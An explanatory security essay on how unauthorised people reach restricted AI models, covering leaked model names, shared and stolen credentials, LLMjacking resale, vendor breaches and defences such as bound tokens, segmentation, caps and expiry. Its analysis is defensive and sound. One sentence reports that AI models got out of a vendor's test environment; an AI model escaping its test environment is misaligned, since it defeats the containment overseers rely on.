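Even if the model's name is random, Dana may be able to find it written down somewhere. Every program that uses Osprey has to contain its name. If fifty organisations have access, the name will be in their engineers' code and settings files, request logs, error reports, and the screenshots they send to colleagues when something doesn't work. Engineers know to keep passwords and keys out of such places, and some software masks them automatically, but few people take the same care with a model's name. The Discord group reportedly ran bots to look for these traces.

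The security firm Praetorian says that if a system grants access to anyone who knows a fixed identifier, that identifier will eventually leak. Auth0's *How Fine Grained Authorization Solves Critical API Security Risk* makes a similar point about bank accounts with random numbers. Random numbers reduce the risk, but they don't stop someone who has found out a number, so the server still has to check that the account belongs to the person asking. Auth0 sells authorisation software and has an interest in this conclusion, though it is hard to see a counterargument.

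A password is also a secret string, but it normally belongs to one person, who can change it after a leak without affecting anyone else. All fifty organisations share Osprey's name, so after a leak the developer cannot tell who was responsible and has to change the name in everyone's software at once.

Random names may still be worth having as an extra obstacle. After the Mythos report, eSecurity Planet recommended unpredictable endpoints alongside strong authentication and rate limits. Random names would probably have slowed the Discord group down, but they become a problem when a developer relies on them and leaves out the access check.

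### A hidden button on Hugging Face

There is good evidence that this kind of mistake happens on large AI platforms. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied how three model hubs worked by reading documentation and code and by testing applications of their own. Model hubs are websites where people publish AI models and small applications that run them. The researchers then built a program to scan the code, software packages and descriptions of 972,546 public applications, collected between September 2024 and December 2025. Hugging Face hosted 938,602 of them, Replicate 25,340 and ModelScope 8,604.

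Every running application keeps a log, which may contain its users' prompts or its developer's keys. Hugging Face tried to limit each log to the application's developer by showing only the developer the button that opened it. But a public interface issued an access token for any public application, and that token also opened the log, so any Hugging Face user could read it. ModelScope restricted the logs themselves to administrators.

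Gu and colleagues looked for code that wrote secrets into the open logs. Their program flagged 936 applications whose developers had followed the platform's official guidance on storing secrets. The researchers checked 500 of these by hand and confirmed a leak in 94, or 18.8%. If the rest are similar, about 175 of the 936 were leaking secrets. Most of the false alarms came from code that logged only part of a key, or logged it only in certain circumstances. The confirmed leaks included keys for AI services, cloud accounts and databases.

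The program also found 9,372 applications that logged what users typed. The logs of 5,755 applications included prompts to language models, and those of 62 included personal medical information. Hugging Face paid the team $2,369 and fixed several of the problems it reported, but the logging flaw remained unfixed when the team wrote the paper.

The study also measured how predictable names are. Of 8,462 organisations with applications on Hugging Face, 4,329 (51%) had the same name as an organisation on GitHub. Those 4,329 had published 10,548 applications, of which 515 (4.9%) had exactly the same name as one of the organisation's GitHub projects. Someone who also tried variations would presumably guess more names. Predictable names were dangerous here because of a separate authorisation fault that let a token issued to a name's previous holder keep working for up to a day if the name changed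 hands.

Gu and colleagues' figures show that a major platform could hide something from its menu and still leave it open to direct requests. They could measure only public applications, most of them by outside developers, so the figures do not show how often AI companies make the same mistake with restricted models.

### When the address is the credential

A secret address is a legitimate form of access control in one case, the capability URL, which contains a long random string and gives access to whoever has it. Password-reset links work this way, and so do shared documents that "anyone with the link" can open. The server looks up the string to find what it permits, so having the address counts as permission and no check is missing.

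Replicate gave each task a random 26-character identifier, and anyone with the identifier could retrieve the task's log. Even if the identifiers used only digits, there would be 10^26 possibilities, and Gu and colleagues found no way to list the ones in use. They concluded that outsiders could read only the logs that developers had shared. They still counted this as a vulnerability, though a much smaller one than Hugging Face's.

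A capability URL is safest when each recipient has a different one, it expires soon, its owner can cancel it, and it gives access to very little. The developer of Osprey might reasonably send a reviewer a link that expires the next day and opens one saved conversation. Such a link is poorly suited to opening the model itself, which is far more valuable than one conversation. The link would be a bearer token, so the developer could not tell the reviewer from anyone she had forwarded it to.

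Addresses are also a bad place to keep secrets because ordinary software copies them. Browsers save them in their history, and several popular web server programs log every requested address by default. Hugging Face put access tokens for private applications and those in developer mode in their web addresses, so these logs recorded the tokens too. Gu and colleagues found 1,807 public applications in developer mode, 15 of which had leaked tokens into their logs. Such a token let an outsider change the application's code. Hugging Face's own tool for training models used the same default logging, and users had made 32,678 public copies of it.

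## How does one contractor's login come to serve other people?

According to Bloomberg's source, one person had a contractor's permissions, but several people used Mythos Preview. Suppose Dana, the contractor in the earlier example, now has permission to use the restricted model Osprey, and the gateway checks this permission on every request. Her friend Eli has no permission, but he can still use Osprey if his requests arrive with her credential.

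The simplest way is for Dana to send Eli her password or key, perhaps because he is curious about the model and she sees no harm in it.

Or perhaps nobody on Dana's team has a personal login, and they all share the password to one account their employer opened. Companies do this because each extra account may cost money or take a week to approve, and because the work has to go on when someone is ill. But people who leave the team still know the password. In Dark Reading's *Cybercrooks Scrape OpenAI API Keys to Pirate GPT-4* (2023), Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group made a similar point about credentials written into a company's code. He said that with staff turnover of around 20% a year, a fifth of the developers leave every year with administrators' credentials.

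A thief can also copy Dana's key without her knowledge, often from a file on her computer or from code she has published. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of a software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, and cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on the public part of GitHub that year. A thief who copies a session token can skip the login, including any second check such as a code on her phone.

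Finally, someone can trick Dana into handing over a token herself. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, a criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6993 ran a fake portal for people who wanted to join a group of AI users. The portal got visitors to paste in data that contained an active access token, so the attackers did not need the visitors' passwords.

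### What the gateway records

| How others got in | Dana's part | What the gateway's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Dana shares her login | Willing | Dana's account, perhaps on a second device |
| The team uses one account | Willing, often at her employer's request | One account on several devices, with no record of who typed what |
| A thief copies her key or session | Unaware | Dana's account, often from an unfamiliar network address |
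| Someone tricks her into handing over a token | Deceived | A genuine login by Dana, then her token from another address |

These logs look alike because the key or token is a bearer credential, which the gateway accepts from anyone who has it, whether Dana, Eli or a thief.

The network address is a weak clue to who is using the login, because Dana's own address changes when she travels or works from a café, and Eli can route his requests through a computer in her city. In one case that Google investigated, the attacker registered a domain resembling the name of one of the victim's internal machines and passed the company's AI traffic through it.

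If a thief used Dana's key to impersonate her, an investigator who reads only the log may accuse her of something she knows nothing about.

### The trade in stolen access

In June 2023, someone was sharing stolen OpenAI keys with a Discord community of more than 800 people. By 2026 this had become a business. *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describes how criminals break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI models at the victims' expense. Jamie Collier of Google said his team had seen only a few such incidents at the start of the year and was now seeing an ecosystem (Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*).

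Some groups sell access that others have stolen. They run what Google calls LLM Mixers, services that pool stolen keys from many companies. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* explains that a customer sends a prompt to the service, which forwards it to the model under one of the stolen keys and returns the answer. The customer pays the reseller, and the developer or cloud provider bills the company whose key was used.

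One reseller, Jet Night, offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, against $100 to $250 for a comparable legitimate subscription. Google believes Jet Night could profit at that price only by using stolen keys. One of its key suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, and the victim faced nearly a million dollars in charges. It is unclear from Infor.pl's account whether all the charges came from those calls. If they did, the calls cost a little under $2 each on average, enough at Mythos Preview's prices for about 80,000 tokens of input or 16,000 of output. Calls that large would suggest long programming jobs more than casual chat.

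Across its cases, Google saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. A second Google report in November described a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that used leaked credentials to make millions of calls in about 24 hours, until someone revoked the credentials (Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026)).

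Some thieves avoid notice at first by testing a key with a request that limits the answer to one token, which costs too little to set off a spending alarm. Resellers can also hide by spreading their customers over many keys. In 2025, Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* reported that one proxy examined by the security firm Sysdig held 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone.

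Revoking a key doesn't necessarily end the trade. Jet Night announced several outages, probably because victims had cancelled their keys, but it found other keys. Some sellers promise a free replacement if a developer blocks the account, and discounts reach 97%, according to Financial Times reporting in LB.ua's *FT* (2026). An intruder with enough rights in the victim's cloud account can also create new credentials there. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on an intruder who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get round usage limits.

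None of this coverage describes anyone reselling a restricted model. That would be harder than reselling an unrestricted one, because a stolen key works for Osprey only if its account has permission to use Osprey, and few accounts do. A private group of friends needs only one such key, but a reseller's customers would all have to share the few available, so each key would show more unusual traffic.

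### The OpenCode breach

A company can lose its keys to AI models even if it keeps them from its staff. OpenCode makes a widely used program that lets AI models write software, and its Console service lets a team share access to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Console stores the team's keys and adds them to members' requests, so the members never see them.

On 17 October 2026, OpenCode confirmed that Console had been breached the night before. It told affected users by email that someone had gained unauthorised access to an old system it was shutting down, and that the provider keys saved in their workspaces might have been exposed (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*). OpenCode said the affected users made up 1.4% of Console users and had all linked an outside provider.

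Some users reported unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars, and several reported more than $1,000, according to UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they considered compromised. OpenAI worked with OpenCode to restore access and return customers' lost credits.

The published accounts don't give the number of people in the 1.4%, the number of keys the intruders took, or how they got into the old system. In July OpenCode's chief executive claimed about 13 million monthly users for OpenCode as a whole, but Console is only one part of it, so 1.4% of 13 million would be a meaningless number.

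OpenCode called the incident part of a large-scale distillation attack but did not explain how it knew. Experts who spoke to TechCrunch pointed out that nobody had proved the keys were used for distillation, and resale would have left the victims with the same unexplained charges.

Console keeps the provider's key in a shared vault, so team members never have it and cannot take it with them when they leave. But OpenAI or Anthropic receives the same key whichever member sent the prompt, so to the provider it is a team account. Anyone who breaks into the vault may also get the keys of many teams.

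In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) found a related limit in a vault made by their own company, Corvic AI. In 16 tests, they found no way for an AI agent's program to read the key that the vault used for it. But when they used their judgement to score the remaining risks out of 25, the risk from overly broad permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because hiding a key does not limit what it can open.

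### Named accounts, passkeys and short-lived tokens

The first remedy is to give each person their own account and key. OpenAI was already recommending individual keys in 2023. When Dana leaves, her employer can close her account without affecting anyone else's access, and the log records whose account sent each prompt. She can still share her login, but only she would face the consequences.

A passkey is a login that Dana cannot give away to a fake website. Her device creates a separate pair of linked keys for each site. The site stores the public key, and the private key stays with Dana. When she logs in, the site sends a random challenge and her device signs it with the private key. Her browser determines which site she is on, so a signature made on a lookalike page does not work on the real one. Some password managers copy passkeys between devices or let people share them, so the developer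 of a restricted model should require a passkey that cannot leave one device.

A passkey would not have helped the people who used UNC6993's fake portal, though, because the attackers took an existing token, and a passkey protects only the login that comes before a token is issued.

Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use what he has copied. They work best with a cap on requests, because at the pace of the Jet Night case, a token that expired after 15 minutes would still have allowed about 16,000 calls, worth around $30,000. They help less if the thief also finds the refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the program uses to get new access tokens. They also don't prevent deliberate sharing, since Dana could send Eli a new token every 15 minutes.

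### Why a copied bound token fails

A bound token works only together with a private key on the user's device. There are two common standards for this. RFC 9449, published in 2023, defines DPoP (short for "demonstrating proof of possession"), which works like this:

1. Dana's laptop creates a key pair. It keeps the private key in a security chip that will sign messages but will not release the key.
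2. When Dana logs in, the laptop sends the public key with a signature made by the private key. The login service issues an access token containing a fingerprint of the public key, and signs the token so that any later change to it will show.
3. For each request to Osprey, the laptop signs a short statement called a proof. It gives the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
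4. The gateway checks the signature on the proof against the public key sent with it, and checks that this key matches the fingerprint in the token. It also checks that the proof is recent and was made for this address and this token.

Suppose Eli copies the token to his own computer. If he sends it alone, the gateway refuses it because there is no proof. If he creates his own key pair and signs a proof with it, the signature is valid, but his public key does not match the fingerprint in the token. If he replaces the fingerprint, the login service's signature on the token becomes invalid. He could also copy one of Dana's old proofs, but it soon expires, and a gateway that records each proof's unique number will reject one that has already been used. He needs Dana's private key, which is in her laptop's chip.

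The other standard, RFC 8705 from 2020, uses mutual TLS. TLS encrypts web connections, and normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, Dana's laptop also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. Her token contains a fingerprint of that certificate, so the server rejects the token if Eli connects with a different certificate or none.

Mutual TLS covers everything sent over the connection, but a DPoP proof does not cover the request body, which contains the prompt and often the model identifier. Someone who captured the token and an unused proof could therefore attach a different prompt for a short time. However, DPoP is easier to use where another server decrypts requests before they reach the gateway, because with mutual TLS that server has to pass on the certificate details in a way that outsiders cannot fake.

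Neither standard requires a security chip. If the program keeps the private key in a file beside the token, malware can copy both. Even with a chip, malware running on Dana's laptop may be able to get signatures from it. The gateway must also stop accepting ordinary keys for Osprey, or a thief will use one of those.

Ordinary keys are still very common. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect AI models to outside tools. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, the login framework that both RFCs extend. These figures suggest how much software would have to change, although the servers are not AI developers' gateways.

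### When the insider is willing

None of this stops Dana from helping Eli. He can send her a prompt in a chat, and she can paste it into her approved laptop and send back the answer. The chip signs each request, so it passes every check at the gateway. She could also write a small program that forwards prompts from the chat automatically, or let Eli control her laptop remotely. A reseller's relay works the same way, except that here the owner of the access is taking part. The Discord group may have worked in a similar way, but nobody has established that.

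Better cryptography would not solve this, because a signature shows only that Dana's device took part in a request, not who came up with the prompt. Ganesan's design has the same limit. He proposes that AI agents hold keys in secure hardware and that a person approve risky actions with a passkey, but his threat model excludes a person who knowingly approves harmful actions.

Binding Dana's token to her laptop is still worthwhile because it prevents Eli from posting the token in a channel for 800 people to use. He needs her laptop to be on, everything he does appears under her name, and his access ends when she loses hers or stops sharing it.

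A personal quota limits how much Dana can pass on. Suppose her work takes about 200 requests a day and the developer allows her 300. That leaves 100 for her friends, enough for a few people making simple websites. The quota would be much less useful to a laboratory that wanted to copy the model. Even with all 300 requests a day, the laboratory would need 500 days to reach 150,000 exchanges, the size of the smallest distillation campaign in Anthropic's February report. But a low quota is hard to combine with evaluation work, where a script may send thousands of test prompts in an afternoon. The developer could run the large test sets itself and keep the low quota for prompts that people type.

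A managed workstation, a computer the developer or vendor controls, slows relaying. It can block remote control and unapproved programs, and stop Dana from copying text between Osprey and her private chats. She can still read Eli's prompt on her phone and retype it. At one prompt every two minutes, she could relay 240 in an eight-hour day if she did nothing else. Retyping is a poor way to run a hacking task with hundreds of rounds, although Dana could run the whole task for him.

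The rest depends on whether Dana expects to get caught and has something to lose. Her contract can forbid relaying, and monitoring may pick up prompts unrelated to her assignment. Bloomberg's source asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal, so the prospect of punishment evidently mattered to that person, though it had not prevented the access. I expect it matters more to someone with a named account and steady work than to a temporary worker using a shared password.

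### What this costs honest contractors

Suppose, with invented figures, that a vendor has 40 evaluators. Managed laptops at $1,500 each would cost $60,000. If the extra logins and blocked programs take ten minutes of each person's day, the team loses 400 minutes a day, which is nearly one full-time worker's day. That lost time could easily cost more than the laptops.

Requiring approved devices and passkeys can burden workers. A freelancer who works for three vendors may need three laptops. Someone who loses the approved device cannot work until a replacement arrives, and may not get paid for the wait. Evaluators who test a model's hacking skills need unusual software, which a locked-down machine is likely to block. Passkeys require a person to touch or unlock something, so automated tests that run overnight need a different credential.

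Monitoring is more intrusive when people work from home, especially if it records the screen. It can also cast suspicion on people who have done nothing wrong, for instance because they are travelling or their assignment involves strange prompts.

The developer can limit these costs by applying the strictest rules only to people who use a restricted model. Someone who evaluates Heron, which is public, has little need for a locked laptop. For Osprey, the vendor should pay for the equipment and the waiting time. It should also be able to open a personal account within hours, because the team will go back to sharing a password if a new account takes a week.

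## Why do vendors offer a way in, and how can their reach be limited?

Dana, the contractor in the earlier examples, has a login because AI developers contract out much of their work to other companies. These vendors supply computers to run models on, and people who write training data, test models and look for security flaws. Some of this work has to happen before a model goes on sale, so some vendors' staff use models that aren't yet available to the public.

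### What vendors do

Data work needs the most people. Developers train models partly on examples people write and on people's judgements of which answer is better. Companies such as Mercor recruit workers for this. Graders who help improve a model before release have to see its answers, but they may not need to use the model, because the developer can generate the answers and send them only the text.

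Evaluators measure what a model can do, including whether it could help someone break into a network. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators who get only the released product cannot find a dangerous ability in time to affect that decision. Evaluators may also ask for a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests, because a refusal can hide what the model can do. An evaluator may therefore have a more dangerous version of a restricted model than any customer.

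Security testers try to get round a model's safeguards or break into the developer's systems. Hosting companies provide the machines.

| Work | Does the vendor need to send requests to an unreleased model? | Does it need the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Data work | Sometimes, though the text of the answers is often enough | No |
| Evaluation | Yes, if the results are to affect the release | Only for the deepest tests |
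| Security testing | Yes, to test the model's safeguards | No |
| Hosting | Hardly, beyond checking that the model runs | Yes, on its machines |

### Customers and workforce

Approved customers can reach a restricted model, and so can the workforce that builds, tests and runs it. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it described the customers, roughly 50 organisations. A customer list does not restrict workers, who get their permissions through employment and vendor contracts and may use different accounts or even a different gateway. Anthropic could have enforced its list perfectly and still have had the April incident, because the person at the centre of Bloomberg's report was a contract evaluator.

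Workforce accounts also tend to give access to more than customer accounts do. A customer buys access to a named product, but people who build and test models move between versions that may change every week, so it is convenient to give them access to everything.

KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes how an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left an API key in public code on GitHub. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including unreleased versions of the chatbot Grok and models that seemed to be trained on internal SpaceX and Tesla data. GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

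### Mercor and LiteLLM

Information leaked from a vendor can also help an intruder, even if nobody misuses the vendor's logins. This reportedly happened with Mercor in the April case.

The trouble began with LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models in one format. Programmers install such tools as packages, ready-made code that runs inside their own programs. If an attacker slips malicious code into a package, that code runs with the permissions of every program that uses the package. LiteLLM is an attractive target because it often has access to programs' keys to AI models.

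According to Tom's Hardware, a group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, and a second group, Lapsus$, used that compromise to break into Mercor, which it had deliberately targeted. The intruders allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data, including profiles and personal information of people Mercor had recruited or considered. Mercor also handles data for AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with the company. Mercor now faces several class actions over the personal information.

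The lawsuits are a matter of public record, but the 4-terabyte figure is an allegation, and Tom's Hardware does not say who made it. Such figures often come from the thieves, who have a motive to exaggerate when they are selling data or demanding a ransom. The article quotes no statement from Mercor, and it does not establish which parts of the story Mercor has confirmed or whether the stolen files included anything belonging to Anthropic.

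The claim that a leaked naming format links Mercor to Mythos Preview rests on Bloomberg's source. Nobody has explained how the format got from Mercor to the Discord group. Members may have had some of the stolen files or seen an extract that someone else posted. It is also unclear why Mercor would have had the format. Instructions telling graders which model to open, or a testing tool's settings, could contain an address.

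The breach at Mercor reportedly gave the group a clue to the model's address, but the group also needed a worker's permissions, which probably came through a different vendor, and a system that failed to block the request. Tom's Hardware therefore overstates Mercor's role when it concludes that the breach at LiteLLM caused the one at Mercor, which caused the one at Anthropic.

The article also cites TechCrunch for the claim that LiteLLM was allegedly breached because of "fake security credentials" from a supplier called Delve. The phrase probably refers to certificates of good security practice. An attacker cannot log in with a false certificate, though it may lead customers to trust a company too much.

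### Fireworks AI

The October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI are much better documented. Fireworks provides the computers and software on which other companies train and run AI models, and has more than 10,000 customers. None of the published notices mentions a restricted model, but three customers (Uber, Cursor and Notion) have described what they lost. Their accounts show in unusual detail what someone can reach with a vendor's credentials.

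On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without authorisation. In customers' evaluation jobs, the intruder had reached environment variables, which are settings where programs often keep keys. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's comparison of the companies' notices, Fireworks at first reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the credentials.

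On 9 November Fireworks added that the intruder had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models", as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. "Incomplete" could mean partial copies or models still in training. The difference matters because a half-trained model may still work.

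Uber had set up a cloud storage area specifically for its vendor's work, and the vendor's credentials gave no access to Uber's other systems. On 7 October someone used those credentials to copy drivers' names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers, along with images of the licences. The breach affected at least 16,236 drivers, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*, which quotes Uber's filing with Iowa's attorney general. Uber had switched on alerts for the storage area, but none went off. Uber said this was because the credentials were valid and the compromise of the vendor's system had opened the data flows.

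Fireworks discovered the intrusion on 6 October, and the theft took place the next day. Uber learned of it on the 9th and cut the data connections that day. Uber controlled the storage area, so it could presumably have closed it on the 6th if it had known.

**Cursor**, which makes a program for writing code with AI, used Fireworks to train and run models. In its case the attacker went from one credential to the next, as Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* recounts:

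1. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a read-only storage area for sharing data. The attacker obtained the key and copied records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025.
2. A few of these records contained other credentials in plain text. They opened online tools that Cursor used for its own work, where the attacker found archived code, some customer-support data and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
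3. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen internal credential to put an altered copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, on Cursor's marketplace for add-ons.

The altered copy tried to install a lasting back door on users' computers. It was available for about 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 users, though Cursor said a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights (CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*). After weeks of investigation, Cursor described the whole chain of events in an update (Rojas, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, 2026).

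Cursor noticed unusual activity and revoked the Fireworks key before the attack on the marketplace. By then the attacker already had the credential for publishing there, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*. The credentials exposed in the session records affected fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers, but the attacker needed only a few that worked. Making the storage area read-only had stopped Fireworks, and anyone with its key, from changing the files, but they could still read any passwords written in them.

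Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, used Fireworks to run some models and to classify users' conversations with its AI assistant. The attackers obtained transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) gives Notion's timeline. Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that intruders had reached a small dataset, which at first seemed to contain only synthetic test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day and deleted all its data there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached customer data, and two days later confirmed that they had. Notion then found working Notion API keys in some of the affected messages and revoked them.

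Notion says Fireworks had promised by contract not to retain its data, but does not explain in its notice why Fireworks had the transcripts. Such a promise gives a customer grounds for complaint afterwards, but an intruder can still copy any data the vendor has failed to delete.

Fireworks also had a second incident, through an outside cloud provider that hosted its research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October. The next day the intruder used the provider to reach those machines and ran a program that exposed more customer data, as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks says it detected the intrusion the same day. The intruder still reached tens of thousands of files, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second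 time in several weeks*.

Fireworks' customers were thus exposed through a company that many of them had probably never dealt with. David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

### How to divide a vendor's access

Segmentation means dividing systems so that access to one part gives no route to the others. Suppose a developer has a public model, Heron, and a restricted one, Osprey, and hires a vendor called Larkfield. One Larkfield team grades Heron's answers, and another tests whether Osprey can break into computers.

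The developer can limit a vendor's reach by giving each project its own account, keys, storage and logs. Someone who steals a key from the Heron team then gets nothing from the Osprey tests. Separate accounts take some extra paperwork, but they let the developer shut down one project without stopping the other. Uber's separate storage area limited the intruder in the same way. The intruder took the drivers' data stored there but could not go further.

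The Osprey team's account is entitled to use only the one named version of Osprey it needs, and the gateway checks this on every request. When a new version needs testing, someone at the developer has to add it. This may delay the team by an hour, but a stolen key will not give access to every model the developer is working on, whereas the Discord group could reportedly use several unreleased ones.

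**Network limits** make a key work only from certain places. The developer can refuse the Osprey team's requests unless they come from Larkfield's managed workstations. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes two cases, traced by the security firm Wiz during the same wave of attacks, that are good evidence for this measure. In each, the unauthorised use began within 30 minutes of the theft, with a single test request from a home internet address. A gateway that accepted requests only from the owner's network would have refused both requests.

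The limit does not stop an intruder who is already working from inside the vendor's systems, so it has to be used alongside the other checks. It should also cover outgoing traffic. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 were a different kind of failure from unauthorised access, in which models got out of a vendor's test environment.

**Vendors should have no route to weights or internal tools.** Larkfield's testers need to send Osprey prompts and read its answers, but they do not need access to the developer's source code, the machines that store Osprey's weights or the system that publishes the developer's software. The developer should also check that the files it shares contain no such route, as Cursor's experience shows. It can search the files for keys before sending them, and it can send less, because a vendor cannot lose data it never received. Intruders who breached Mixpanel,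 an analytics company that OpenAI used, could get some users' names, email addresses and rough locations but no conversations, passwords or keys, according to OpenAI's statement in Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT is sending data breach ‘warning’ to users, here’s what it means*.

The same approach would reduce leaks of naming clues. In everything it sends to Larkfield, the developer can call Osprey "model 7", a label that works only inside that project. A stolen instruction sheet would then reveal nothing about how the developer names its other models.

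A hosting company is the exception, because its machines have to hold the weights. The developer can encrypt the stored copies and limit which of the host's staff can log in to those machines, but it cannot simply remove the host's access to the weights.

**A cap on use** limits how much someone can do with a working key. In one of Wiz's cases, about 800,000 calls came through a stolen key in 30 hours, or 7 a second. In the other, about 1.7 million calls came from a single address in 13 hours, or 36 a second, and more than a million succeeded. At those average rates, a cap of 10,000 calls a day would have stopped the day's traffic after about 23 minutes in the first case and 5 minutes in the second.

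The person using the account must not be able to raise its spending cap. At OX Security, a developer who had accidentally spent the company's monthly Cursor budget found that he could raise the limit to more than $1 million without being an administrator, and the administrator received no notification (ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company’s entire Cursor budget in one sitting*). Caps were also off by default, so a company that had never looked at the setting had no protection.

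**An expiry date** ends access even if nobody remembers to revoke it. In Wiz's cases, heavy use began on the fourth day after the theft in one and after seven days in the other, perhaps because the thieves needed time to pass the keys on. Keys that lasted one day would have expired by then. Thieves would adapt by using short-lived keys at once, but they would have less time to sell them and less access to sell. An expiry date also cuts off contractors who keep a login after finishing a job, which may have happened in the April case.

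These limits work best if the developer enforces them on its own systems. Larkfield may use a tool like LiteLLM or rent machines from a provider the developer has never heard of. The developer cannot inspect every company Larkfield relies on, but it can decide what any request from Larkfield's account may do.

### How much do the limits save?

Engineers use "blast radius" for everything an intruder can reach or use with one compromised credential before someone cuts it off. For a key to AI models, a rough measure is the number of tokens the intruder could process:

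models × tokens per model per day × days until access ends.

The table compares two invented accounts.

| | Loose account | Tight account | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 6 | 1 | 6-fold |
| Tokens per model per day | 50 million | 2 million | 25-fold |
| Days until access ends | 14 | 1 | 14-fold |
| Total tokens | 4.2 billion | 2 million | 2,100-fold |

The reductions multiply (6 × 25 × 14 = 2,100), so several moderate limits can achieve as much as one severe limit. Halving all three numbers would cut the total to an eighth. At Mythos Preview's prices, the loose account allows $105,000 to $525,000 of use, depending on the mix of input and output, and the tight account allows $50 to $250.

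Fourteen days is realistic, since the Discord group reportedly had access for about that long before Bloomberg published its report. The xAI key was worse because it opened at least 60 models for 59 days after GitGuardian's first warning. That is at least 3,540 times the exposure of a key that opens one model for one day, before counting tokens.

An intruder keeps access until the key expires or somebody notices the intrusion and revokes the key. An expiry date therefore adds little if the developer catches intruders within hours, and matters most when detection fails.

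A token count is a good measure of some dangers and a poor one of others. It works well for the bill and for distillation, because someone copying a model needs a great many answers. But a single harmful answer may be enough for someone who wants to break into one company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attempt to write a working exploit takes 100,000 tokens and succeeds one time in ten. The loose account allows 42,000 attempts and would produce about 4,200 exploits. The tight account allows 20 attempts and would produce 2 on average. The chance of getting at least one is

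1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

The limits therefore cut the expected number of exploits 2,100-fold, but they lower the chance of getting at least one only from near certainty to 88%. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, whereas against a real target they may all fail for the same reason. Even so, a cap that keeps the bill very small may allow enough use for an attacker with a single target.

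The count also gives every model equal weight. If five of the six models are on public sale and the sixth is Osprey, removing the five cuts the number of tokens to a sixth but hardly reduces the danger. Removing Osprey from accounts that do not need it would reduce it far more.

### Do tight limits weaken outside testing?

The tight account, with its two million tokens, would be nearly useless to a serious evaluator. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, it allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt, so two million would have covered 2% of one attempt. All ten attempts could use a billion tokens, and ten is still a small sample. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range would narrow to about 21% to 40%,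 but the test could take 10 billion tokens.

Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluators already get too little access, information and time. For example, the AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators might miss one of a model's abilities before the developer releases the model to everyone. That could do more harm than a leak to a few people on Discord, so a developer that tightened security by cutting evaluators' access might make the world less safe.

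The same paper divides access to the model into three kinds. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. White-box access exposes all of the internals and lets evaluators retrain the model. Deeper access helps evaluators find more problems but carries more risk. Token probabilities can help someone work out the model's size and design, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version in a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates and white-box access for models with a step-change in ability. This creates a conflict, because evaluators most need deep access to the models that most need guarding.

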